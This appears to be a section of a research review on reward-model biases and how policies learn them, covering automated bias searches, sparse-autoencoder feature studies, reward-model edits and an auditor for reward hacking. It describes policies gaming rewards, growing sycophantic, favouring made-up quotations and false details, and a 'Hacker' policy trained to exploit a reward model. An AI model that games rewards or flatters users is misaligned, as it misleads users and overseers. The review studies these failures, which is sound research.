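The target was Skywork-V2-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time and is a newer relative of the Skywork model that Nadaf examined. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of the candidates passed the last test for both the reward model and the judge.

Ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score by about 0.9, but the judge had no preference either way, so the phrase does not count as a bias. A policy trained against the reward model might still learn it. A full forecast of the policy's behavior would have to include such harmless habits, which a list of biases defined this way leaves out.

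Another candidate, writing long paragraphs instead of punchy lines for TikTok ideas, had the highest bias strength of any candidate with GPT-5-mini's edits (6.37), but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two rewriters' edits. GPT-5-mini's edits gave the highest of the three estimates for 12 of the 17 candidates. The search had used only GPT-5-mini's edits, so it had probably selected some attributes because of quirks in how that model adds them.

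The strangest bias that passed was triple spacing between words. The search reached it by accident, after one sampled response about politics contained a typo. The proposer suggested "minor spelling or typographical errors", which the reward model penalized, with a bias strength of −0.40. The next variation, repeated words, scored even lower, at −0.76. Extra spacing then scored +0.91, and the search ended at triple spacing. On the unseen political prompts, triple spacing raised the reward model's score by 1.0 to 1.3, depending on the rewriter, but the judge preferred it only 2% of the time.

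The preference varies by topic. Triple spacing raises the score by 2.37 when a user wants a conspiracy theory affirmed and lowers it by 3.68 in a workplace email. It clearly raises the score on 11 topics and clearly lowers it on 7. The unweighted average over all 20 topics is about +0.07, so a policy that learned the same spacing habit for every prompt would gain almost nothing.

More worryingly, the search found that the reward model favors a short made-up quotation from a named official in answers to questions about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader preference, so they wrote their own attribute for specific but false details that were not obviously wrong. Its bias strength was 2.52, about twice that of the quotation, and its judge win rate was 0.156. The search had found a real bias but described it too narrowly. Wang and colleagues speculate that such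 preferences help explain why RLHF can make language models more convincing without making them more accurate, an effect earlier researchers had reported.

The study covers only one family of reward models because calls to the judge were expensive. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on all three.

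### What the search can miss

To estimate how much the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases. They chose three attributes that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. They added a fixed bonus to the reward whenever the attribute was present, subtracted the same amount from the judge's score, and added random noise to both. Then they checked whether the proposer named the attribute.

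The proposer often listed the rewarded attribute even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. This suggests that it lists attributes that vary among the responses, whether or not they track the score, and that later measurements must remove the false leads. Detection depended heavily on how often the attribute appeared in the sampled responses. It was best when many responses had the attribute and many lacked it, and it got worse as the attribute became very rare or very common. The estimates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. All three attributes are also familiar ones that a language model might guess unprompted, so recall for something as odd as triple spacing is probably lower. The test covered only the first step, and later variations can reach attributes that no sampled response contains.

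This weakness matters less for forecasting than for auditing. Attributes that appear in a moderate share of responses are the easiest to discover, and weak optimization also changes them the most. A search limited to sampled responses would therefore tend to miss biases that a policy is unlikely to learn soon. The rounds of variation make the audit more thorough, but they also find biases, such as triple spacing, that matter only if the policy produces such text during training.

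Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The search is exhaustive only for answers one token long. Across ten reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. Christian and colleagues expect the difference to carry over to policies, but their evidence is the reward models' scores.

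In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another. They tested each explanation by adding the behavior it named to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one, and trained the explainer to favor explanations that passed both tests. On one reward model, 48% of its explanations passed, compared with 36% for GPT-4o without this training. About half of the trained explainer's explanations were therefore wrong, or at least unsupported, which is a good reason to measure an explanation's effect before believing it.

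He and colleagues also repaired a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model by fine-tuning it on pairs where the worse response showed one of six suspected biases. Its score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so knowing the biases accounted for only 2.5 points of the 8.5-point gain.

This evidence doesn't show whether reading features works better. Wang and colleagues say their early attempts to find undesirable sparse autoencoder features that raise the reward were "not as fruitful", though they still consider the approach viable. They give no figures. A fair comparison would need both methods to search the same reward model for the same planted biases.

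### From a list of biases to a forecast

The data allow a rough check of Wang and colleagues' warning that a policy may never learn some of these biases. The table shows seven of the ten biases that passed, with bias strengths and win rates averaged over the three rewriters. The last column is calculated from the attribute odds rule with β = 0.5, under the assumptions that the sampled responses come from the reference policy and that responses with and without the attribute do not otherwise differ.

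| Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate | Share of sampled responses | Predicted share after ideal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional | 2.82 | 0.21 | 6.0% | 95% |
| Explains terms in brackets | 1.72 | 0.34 | 5.5% | 65% |
| Opens with a claim of objectivity | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.4% | 5% |
| Quotes an official without a source | 1.21 | 0.13 | 1.6% | 15% |
| Triple spaces | 1.16 | 0.02 | 0.0% | near 0% |
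| Claims to keep learning from interactions | 0.79 | 0.12 | 10.2% | 35% |
| Praises the user's vigilance | 0.56 | 0.22 | 33.1% | 60% |

Praise for vigilance has the lowest bias strength in the table, yet it would appear in most responses to conspiracy theorists. Its true strength may be higher, because the "without" version in each pair was the original response, and a third of the originals already contained such praise. The reward model's preference for triple spaces is twice as strong, but at this β it multiplies the odds of triple spaces by only about 10.

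Under stronger optimization, the forecast for triple spaces depends heavily on the starting rate, which is known only as a rounded 0.0%. With β at 0.1, the odds rise about 100,000-fold, so a rate of one in a million would become roughly one in ten after ideal training. Real training would seldom sample anything that rare, but the policy could learn to use triple spaces in smaller steps if a single extra space already raised the score.

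The other rows depend on nothing else differing, which cannot be checked with edited pairs. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy whose better answers tended to mention "AI". Best-of-N selection made the word more common, even under reward models that showed no preference for it on matched pairs.

Wang and colleagues did not train a policy. Checking the table would require one training run against Skywork-V2-8B and a count of each attribute in the policy's responses before and after.

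### Describing the preference data instead

A developer could also start one step earlier, with the human choices the reward model learns from. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) represent each response with a general-purpose text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. They train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two responses' embeddings, so its features describe how the responses differ. Each dataset gets 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes the chance that people choose a response, holding length constant.

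Across seven datasets, these few features predicted people's choices better than chance, with about two thirds of the improvement that a trained reward model achieved. On LMArena, where users vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. In the HH data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowered it by 14 points. That fits the "I don't know" feature that Riggs and Brinkmann found inside a reward model trained on HH.

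Movva and colleagues note that their features only correlate with people's choices, but that a model can learn a correlation whether or not it is causal. To test this on the LMArena refusals, they reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and its other abilities did not get measurably worse.

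That experiment used a reward model, so it shows that the features describe what a reward model will learn from the data. For policies, Movva and colleagues point to earlier findings that training on HH makes language models overconfident and that training on LMArena votes makes them less safe. Both findings match the features but were reported before the features were extracted, so the agreement explains known results and does not test a prediction.

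## Comparing the reward with features inside the trained policy

Riggs and Brinkmann, Nadaf, and Wang and colleagues did not train policies. Other researchers have started with a trained policy and looked for traces of the reward in its activations. In an early attempt, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tuned small language models on feedback they knew exactly, then used the models' activations to estimate the feedback a given text would receive. Where the estimate differed from the true feedback, they suspected that the policy had learned something other than what the training rewarded.

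### Policies tuned on known feedback

In their main task, Marks and colleagues used PPO to train three models of 70 to 160 million parameters to complete the openings of film reviews, with a reward for positive words. The ratings came from VADER, a list of words that human annotators scored from −4 to +4. The reward was the sum of the ratings in the text divided by 5, capped at ±10, so each use of "great" (3.1) added 0.62.

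Two further tasks used DPO. One trained policies on the HH data to be helpful and harmless, and the other used a dataset in which the preferred response is the more toxic one. The experiments on these tasks also included Gemma-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters.

Marks and colleagues picked the five MLP layers whose weights changed most during the policy's training and trained sparse autoencoders on their activations. They built sets of three matched texts, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations on the positive and neutral texts as the strength of the implicit positive feedback, and the distance between the negative and neutral texts, with a minus sign, as the negative feedback. They then trained a linear probe to predict these signed distances from the autoencoder features. On the film task, they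 compared the probe's predictions with the VADER ratings. On the DPO tasks, they used the probe only to classify the feedback as positive or negative.

| Policy | Film task: Kendall's tau (p-value) | HH task: accuracy | Toxicity task: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 (0.26) | 99.92% | 99.88% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 (0.014) | 100.00% | 99.90% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 (0.48) | 99.90% | 99.80% |
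| Gemma-2b | not tested | 99.97% | 99.88% |

Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that the probe puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. The best result was 0.093, so the probe ordered about 55% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What the probes measured

The near-perfect accuracies on the DPO tasks are weaker evidence than they look, because the experimenters supplied the sign of every label. For the toxicity task, they swapped the positive and negative texts because that training rewarded toxicity. The probe therefore learned to distinguish toxic from harmless text whether the policy was trained to be toxic or harmless, and only the labels differed. A policy that had learned nothing from its feedback would probably give the same accuracy, as long as its activations distinguished toxic from harmless text. Running the same probe on the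 untuned models would have tested this, but Marks and colleagues report no such control. Their baseline was an untrained probe, which tests the probe rather than the policy.

The match is poor on the film task, which is more demanding. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recovering exact ratings, and note that the probes usually got the sign right, for 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with the correlations. If positive and negative words were equally common, signs that accurate would produce a tau of at least 0.3 even if the probe ordered words of the same sign at random. The two results probably come from different sets of words, or from a set with far more words of one sign than the other.

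Individual errors are also hard to interpret. The probe on GPT-Neo-125m gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although VADER rates it 2.7. The policy may have failed to learn that "precious" earns reward, or the autoencoder or the probe may have lost the information. The probes did better on words the policy generated more often. This could be because PPO teaches a policy little about words it rarely writes, or because rare words give the autoencoder and the probe less to learn from.

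Marks and colleagues also had GPT-4 read descriptions of the features and pick those that seemed relevant to the film task, then ablated them to test their causal effect. Ablation lowered the average reward of the policy's completions from 1.95 to 1.69 for Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 for Pythia-70m, but left it at 1.43 for GPT-Neo-125m. They did not report ablating random features for comparison, so part of the drop may come from general damage to the model.

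In an appendix, Marks and colleagues replaced the word list with a learned reward, a small neural network that classifies sentiment. Of 50 features examined in the policy tuned on it, 21 had descriptions mentioning opinions or reviews of films, compared with 13 in the untuned model. They concluded that they could not tell from this whether the policy had properly internalized the reward, partly because they fed the models only film reviews. They did not look inside the sentiment classifier, so here too they did not compare the reward's features with the policy's.

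### From implicit reward model to learned feedback pattern

The earlier version of the paper, *Beyond Training Objectives*, had a bolder framing, using the term "implicit reward model" for the changes during RLHF that lead a model to generate high-reward text. It fitted a linear function to the policy's activations to construct a reward model with the same kind of inputs and outputs as the real one, for direct comparison.

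The final version replaces this term with "learned feedback patterns", meaning activation patterns that a model learns during RLHF and that improve its performance on the training task. The new term implies less, since a policy can write cheerful reviews without containing anything that scores reviews. The implicit reward in DPO is a different quantity and can be computed without a probe.

Under either definition, the pattern must be something that training changed. Finding it requires comparing the trained policy with the model before training, and the probing did not include this comparison.

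### One dictionary for a whole training run

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, based their method on that comparison. Feature numbers in a sparse autoencoder are arbitrary, so feature 500 in one does not correspond to feature 500 in another trained separately. The researchers therefore trained a single autoencoder on pooled activations from the starting model and every saved checkpoint, so that each of its 12,288 features stands for the same direction throughout training.

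The main policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps, with 13 saved checkpoints including the starting model. The reward was a fixed rule that gave 1 if the answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as an answer tag, and 0 otherwise. Most of the change was in about ten features near the end of the network. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, and the breaks between paragraphs or reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting text.

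Du and colleagues also selected features by how strongly their average activation at each checkpoint correlated with the training reward, keeping those with a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 in either direction. The strengthened features again responded mostly to formatting and reasoning-step markers. One that responds to paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93, and two that respond to new lines and section headings had correlations of 0.88.

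A correlation of 0.9 is weak evidence that the reward favors paragraph breaks. If the reward climbs steadily over 13 checkpoints, every feature that also climbs steadily will have a correlation near 1, whatever the cause. With thousands of features, some will pass the threshold for unrelated reasons. The coefficient also depends mostly on small, late movements, because Spearman correlation uses only rank order and about 86% of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 steps, before the second checkpoint.

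### Steering the starting model

Du and colleagues also tested whether the strengthened features had a causal effect. They added the features' directions to the starting model's activations at layer 27 of 28, at four doses and without any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Uses the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
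| Steered, dose 5 | 7.5% | 25.0% | 31.7% |
| Steered, dose 10 | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Steered, dose 15 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Steered, dose 20 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

At dose 10, the steered model did about as well as the trained one on all three measures. Steering in random directions did not produce the same peak, so the effect doesn't come from just any disturbance of that layer. Du and colleagues report that steering recovered about 80% of the training gain, although in this table the steered model slightly exceeds the trained one. The test was small, with wide margins of error, and they chose the best dose on the same problems they used to report its results.

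The last column explains most of the gain. The starting model could already solve more than a quarter of the problems but seldom put the answer where the grader would find it. In a related experiment, Du and colleagues took 29 problems that a mathematics model got wrong before training and right afterwards. When they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved every one at least once. This fits the view that training reweights text the reference policy could already produce.

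Features that carry out the arithmetic were harder to find. Du and colleagues selected a set of them using four criteria, including high activation on the starting model's rare correct answers. Ablating these features in the trained model cut accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems, from 35.8% to 24.2%. Ablating formatting features, or random sets of the same size, changed accuracy very little. But forcing the arithmetic features to activate in the starting model recovered only about 6 points of the roughly 34-point gain from training. Du and colleagues highlight none of these features for their growth or their correlation with reward, even though the reward required correct answers.

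### Why a feature can rise without earning reward

The reward rule never checked for paragraph breaks. To see why they became more common anyway, consider how GRPO assigns credit when every reward is 0 or 1. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) shows that GRPO favors any feature that is more common among successful responses than among failed ones to the same prompt. Let q be the share of a group's responses that succeed. Averaging each response's credit over the responses that have the feature, and counting the others as zero, gives

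push on the feature = √(q(1 − q)) × (share of successes with it − share of failures with it)

Suppose 8 of 16 responses succeed, and step breaks appear in 7 of the successes and 3 of the failures. The push toward step breaks is then 0.5 × (0.875 − 0.375) = 0.25. A feature that the grader did check would get the same push with the same counts. If all 16 responses succeed or all 16 fail, the rewards are equal and there is no push.

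This difference can show up later in training. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the policy's responses to training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high, because the policy had learned to write only the answer tag, without reasoning steps. Anyone who had concluded from the early checkpoints that the reward favored step markers would have predicted more of them. The same policy still wrote solutions of normal length on problems outside its training set.

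*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a similar problem. To look for signs of good reasoning, it compares features on 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward reasoning texts. But the high-reward texts were also longer, and the features that separated the two groups mostly reflected whether the text had reached a complete answer.

Steering established that the strengthened directions, added together, make the model use the wrapper, which the reward required. It is still unclear whether the label "paragraph break" describes what those directions do to the output, because a direction can be most active at the end of a paragraph and still mainly affect what the model writes next.

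### A match found after training

Both studies are retrospective. Marks and colleagues knew the reward and looked for it in the finished policy. Du and colleagues chose features by how much they had changed or how closely they had tracked the reward, and both measures require the whole training run. Their dictionary was also trained partly on activations from the later checkpoints, so it could not have existed beforehand. A dictionary can be trained in advance, however. *SAEPO* (2026), which uses features to assign credit to individual tokens, trains its autoencoder before policy optimization and keeps it fixed.

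Neither study reports which of the features a list written in advance would have included, or how many others it would have contained. Du and colleagues' rule rewards two things, a correct answer and a wrapper. Someone who read the rule could have predicted more wrappers, but would have had no reason to predict fewer mentions of people and units, because that decrease also depends on what else the starting model's successful answers had in common.

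Their data also suggest a limit on how accurate any forecast at this level could be. They trained policies with four reinforcement learning algorithms and found that the changes in features had an average correlation of 0.42 between algorithms. A forecast based only on the reward would be the same for all four, so it could not be very accurate for each. Giving the untrained model a few worked examples in its prompt shifted its features in a way that correlated at 0.46 with the shift from reinforcement learning. This result may be more useful to a forecaster, who can measure the shift from prompting without training a policy or examining the reward.

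Some newer methods use the reward model but still work backwards from the policy's behavior. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, save checkpoints of a policy during training and ask a language model to describe how the policy's responses are changing. They keep the descriptions that together best predict the reward model's scores on those responses. With open reward models, a short list of such objectives accounted for over 90% of the reward's behavior. In a case study on safety, the list included a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts. The method explains the reward on text that the policy came to write, where an explanation matters most, but that text does not exist until training is under way. *IR3* (2026) instead reconstructs the reward from the trained policy and then divides it among features.

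A single study can include both a forecast made before training and a match that uses training results. *CriticHack* (2026) examines robot policies trained against rewards that score camera images. The researchers used the starting policy's attempts to predict whether training would make the robot choose the wrong object more often. In a stacking task, they made three predictions before training, and all three were correct. For a group of drawer tasks, they set the strength of optimization to match the reward gain that training had reached, so one of the inputs came from the finished run.

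### Predicting feature changes from preference data

The closest thing to a direct test of reward features against policy features uses preference data instead of a reward model. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) asked which features separate chosen responses from rejected ones, and whether the same features change when a policy trains on those choices. Movva and colleagues had described preference data in a similar way, but they tested their descriptions by retraining a reward model, not a policy.

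Bhalla and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on example answers from Dolci, a public post-training dataset. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its later layers and grouped features that tend to be active together. They also sorted Dolci's preference pairs by the content of the responses, ignoring which response was chosen. Within each group of pairs, they measured how much more often a group of features appeared in the chosen response than in the rejected one, and subtracted the same difference for the rest of the dataset. Without this subtraction, many features could look preferred only because chosen responses are longer on average. They kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

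Bhalla and colleagues then trained the policy with DPO, sampled its responses before and after training, and measured the change in each group of features. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the observed changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. They expected the lower figure because many of those kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data and may barely affect training.

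The features also led to predictions about behavior. They showed that Dolci has many examples where the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, and the policy scored lower on safety after DPO than before. The prompt-level version predicted more flattery of users' physics theories and more links in answers on sensitive topics, and both increased.

This is a much better test than a match found afterwards, since the predictions use only the starting model and the data. But it leaves out the step where a reward model might go wrong. DPO trains on the same preference pairs used to make the prediction, and Bhalla and colleagues sampled the policy on prompts from the same dataset. A reward model used with PPO has to extrapolate from such pairs to the policy's new responses. That extrapolation can be odd, as with triple spacing, and a count of features in the preference data could miss such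 a bias entirely.

### The test nobody has run

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no study that lists a reward model's features, trains a policy against that reward model, and then scores the list against what the policy learned. It also found no study that uses a shared dictionary to map features between a reward model and the policy trained against it.

One tool for building a shared dictionary is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once so that each feature has a direction in every model. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) uses one to compare a base model with versions fine-tuned on examples and by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning mostly changed the strength of shared features and created far fewer new ones than fine-tuning on examples did. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026)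 applies the same approach to one learned skill, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends it to models with different designs. None of the three papers includes a reward model, but *SteerRM* applies autoencoders trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to one. Researchers could try the same autoencoders on a policy trained from that base model.

Researchers could run a simpler test without a shared dictionary. They would rank a reward model's features by their causal effect on the score, using responses from the reference policy, and record which features they expect to become more common. After training the policy, they would run its responses from before and after training through the reward model and count how often each feature was active. Because the same reward model would process both sets of responses, any difference in the counts would come from what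 the policy wrote. A shared dictionary would add information about whether the policy internally represents the property a feature detects, but a developer wouldn't need that information to predict the policy's habits.

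## Editing the reward model and training the policy again

A trained policy may show more of an attribute that the reward model favors without that preference being the cause. The attribute may have increased because it occurred alongside something else that earned reward, as step breaks did in Du and colleagues' mathematics runs. To separate these explanations, a researcher can change the suspected part of the reward model, train the policy again from the same starting point with the same prompts and settings, and compare the policies as well as the reward model's scores. If that part caused the increase, the second policy should show less of the attribute.

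Singhal and colleagues did something similar when they balanced preference data by length. But they had to train a new reward model, which may have differed from the old one in other ways. Editing a single vector in an existing reward model changes much less.

### How BiasReducer chooses an edit

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit only w, the weight vector of the scalar head. They name seven attributes in advance: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy.

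To detect these attributes, they train a variant of a sparse autoencoder on about 54,000 preference pairs, using the difference between the final activations of the preferred and rejected responses. They reserve one feature for each attribute and train it to follow a measurement, such as the difference in word count. For most attributes, they also use responses rewritten to raise or lower the attribute. On held-out pairs, the features' correlation with the measurements averaged 0.55, compared with 0.26 for the best-matching features of an ordinary autoencoder.

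They then compute the covariance between the final activation h and each feature's activation across individual responses. This gives a direction C, along which the final activation tends to move as the attribute increases. The edited head is

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

The covariance between the score and the feature is w · C under the original head and (1 − λ) × (w · C) after the edit. Setting λ = 1 therefore removes the linear relation between them, and a larger λ reverses it. Suppose w = (2, −1) and C = (1, 1), so w · C = 1. With λ = 1, the head becomes (1.5, −1.5) and its product with C is 0. With λ = 2, the head becomes (1, −2) and the product is −1, so this head penalizes the direction as strongly as the original head rewarded it.

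For each attribute, Liu and colleagues try twelve values of λ between 0.125 and 2. They keep the value that changes scores most without lowering the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than 2 percentage points. For a new dataset, they rank the attributes by how strongly the score varies with each one and how much its edit changes the scores, then combine up to four edits.

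Shapira and colleagues' theory of weak optimization supports targeting the covariance between score and attribute, as long as it is measured on the reference policy's responses. BiasReducer measures it on a public preference dataset and pools responses to different prompts, whereas GRPO only compares responses to the same prompt. An edit that removes the covariance in the dataset may therefore leave some of it in the responses the policy is trained on.

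### Two rewards, one training procedure

Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks of superficial bias. To train the policy, Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral reward model. This was a favorable case, because the model had the largest gain of the five on pairs where people had preferred a clearly shorter response with no more formatting than the other. Its accuracy on those pairs rose from 20% to 56% after the edit.

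Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were each trained with GRPO for 80 rounds, once against the original reward model and once against the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their responses to 100 new prompts. It rated quality from 1 to 10, and marked verbosity and sycophancy only where the user's request did not warrant them.

| Policy | Stage | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Average words |
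|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original reward model | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original reward model | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited reward model | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

The Qwen result is consistent with the edited directions having caused most of the verbosity. Training against the original reward model made verbose responses 21 points more common, while training against the edited one made them only 5 points more common. Responses grew by 57 words with the original reward model and by 11 with the edited one.

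The Llama result is harder to interpret. Training against the original reward model raised Llama's verbosity by only 4 points, but training against the edited one lowered it to 11 points below where it started. If the edit had only made the reward model indifferent to verbosity, the rate should have stayed about the same, unless verbose responses scored worse for other reasons. The edit may have turned a preference for length into a penalty. When Liu and colleagues applied a single edit to the Mistral model, its accuracy on the pairs described above rose by 7 points with λ at 0.5, by 22 with λ at 1, and by 31 at the strength their procedure chose. That strength was therefore probably above 1.

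The sycophancy figures are based on very few responses. Qwen's fall from 8% to 4% is a difference of only four responses and could easily be chance, while Llama's fall from 11% to 3% is somewhat more convincing. Each policy was trained only once per reward model, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. The edit also combined several attributes, and the drop in sycophancy might have come from the length edit, since shorter answers leave less room for flattery. Training against one edit at a time would help test this, as would a control edit of the same size in a random direction.

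Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, removing one source of variation strengthens the effect of the others. Suppose length makes rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, and correctness independently adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total standard deviation is about 1.12, so a response that earns 0.5 more for correctness gets about 0.45 more credit after rescaling. If an edit removes the effect of length, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 and the same 0.5 earns 1 more credit. The push toward correct answers more than doubles, although the reward model scores correctness exactly as before. This might help explain Qwen's higher quality after the edit, but the rescaling would also strengthen any bias the edit missed.

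### Biases that a linear edit can remove

Fein and colleagues ask which biases are simple enough for this kind of repair. They average the final activations of texts that have an attribute, subtract the average for matched texts that lack it, and scale the difference to length 1 to get a direction p. In a step they call null-space projection, they replace h with h − (p · h)p before passing it to the head. With a linear head, this is equivalent to subtracting (w · p)p from w, so it is BiasReducer's edit with λ = 1 and a direction chosen differently.

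The projection reduced biases related to length, uncertainty and position. An older reward model favored long answers, while several newer ones, trained on data curated to prevent this, had overcorrected and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. The projection reduced both errors. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had cut the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%, and the projection made this drop smaller. It also significantly reduced position bias, where the score depends on the correct option's place in a list, in three of the five models.

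The projection did not cleanly remove sycophancy. Even on questions that the reward models otherwise got right, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion 24 to 63% of the time. The projection could not lower this rate without making the models agree less with users who were right, or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues also classify a weak preference for the writing styles of particular language models as resistant. They sort biases by whether a linear fix works, and don't claim that the network represents each fixable bias as exactly one direction.

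They did not train a policy, and they say they did not examine how far policies learn these biases. Their closest test was best-of-N selection from 64 candidates, where removing the length direction cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length within a prompt from 0.10 to 0.04.

The sycophancy result seems to conflict with the table above, in which a linear edit came with less sycophancy in both policies. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) also reported that several open models became less sycophantic when optimized against a reward that penalized signs of sycophancy inside the reward model. But Liu and colleagues' judge marked only unwarranted agreement, so a policy that had become reluctant to agree with anyone would have looked like an improvement, although the quality ratings might have reflected some of the damage.

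### What else an edit changes

An edit may remove more than its label suggests. Liu and colleagues compared two directions for editing the same attributes. Editing along the autoencoder's own direction for a feature improved the three benchmarks by only about half a point each, while editing along the covariance direction improved them by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points. The covariance direction includes whatever tends to vary with the attribute, so some of its success may come from removing those other properties. This may not matter to a developer who only wants a better reward model, but it makes it harder to tell whether the feature labelled "length" caused a habit.

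Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *HARVE*, with directions taken from pairs in which a reward model had preferred a flawed response. They split each direction into a part shared with general presentation style and a remainder specific to the flaw. On average, removing the style part lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points, while removing the remainder raised it by 5.3. Removing the whole direction raised it by 16.7, so the most effective edit was also the one whose target is hardest to name. They did not test the edited reward models in policy training.

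Some side effects of editing a reward model show up in its accuracy. *SteerRM* switches off ten formatting features, which raised accuracy by 7.3 points where the wrong answer had the better formatting and lowered it by 5.1 points where the right answer did. Some loss on the easier pairs, where the right answer was better formatted, is expected because formatting had been a clue to the right answer. But when the same study switched off features in the Tulu reward model that had been found in a Skywork reward model, accuracy on the easier pairs fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, close to guessing.

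Fein and colleagues found that the same edit can help one reward model and harm another. They removed the directions associated with stated confidence, then measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model and fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

Training a policy can make such errors more serious. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts editing a reward with editing a model that only makes predictions, because policy optimization searches for high-scoring behavior and can exploit mistakes in the edited reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias can redirect optimization toward related biases, and that corrections for length are most likely to interact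 with sycophancy and expressed confidence. Sycophancy did not rise in Liu and colleagues' runs. Their judge also checked for unsupported confidence, but their published results for these runs omit it.

### Auditing responses during training

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) reduce the reward for individual suspect responses instead of editing the reward model. They first train a policy, the Hacker, to exploit the reward model for high scores, while a classifier, the Auditor, learns to recognize these exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with PPO, multiplying each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine.

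For Llama-3.1-8B, the sycophancy rate was 34.1% before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after ordinary PPO and 36.4% after PPO with the Auditor. Helpfulness rose almost as much with the Auditor (from 44.8 to 78.6) as with ordinary PPO (to 79.2). PPO against a reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits resulted in a sycophancy rate of 43.1%.

The activations evidently contained information that the score did not use. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits that also had high rewards. The average reward was 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. However, the Auditor learned this distinction from a policy that had already trained against the reward model. It can recognize the kinds of exploits that optimization has already produced, which is easier than predicting them from the reward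 model alone. It also gives a probability without identifying the feature responsible, so its success does not confirm any particular interpretation of the reward model.

### Suspected and unsuspected biases

The edit-and-retrain experiment supports a causal claim about verbosity, a habit researchers had suspected for years. It is much weaker evidence on whether interpreting the reward model would have uncovered a habit nobody had thought of. BiasReducer does some diagnosis, since it ranks attributes for a new dataset without knowing which responses people preferred. On a benchmark covering seven kinds of bias, the edits it selected included the most useful one in 86% of cases, while four edits picked at random would be expected to include it in 57%.

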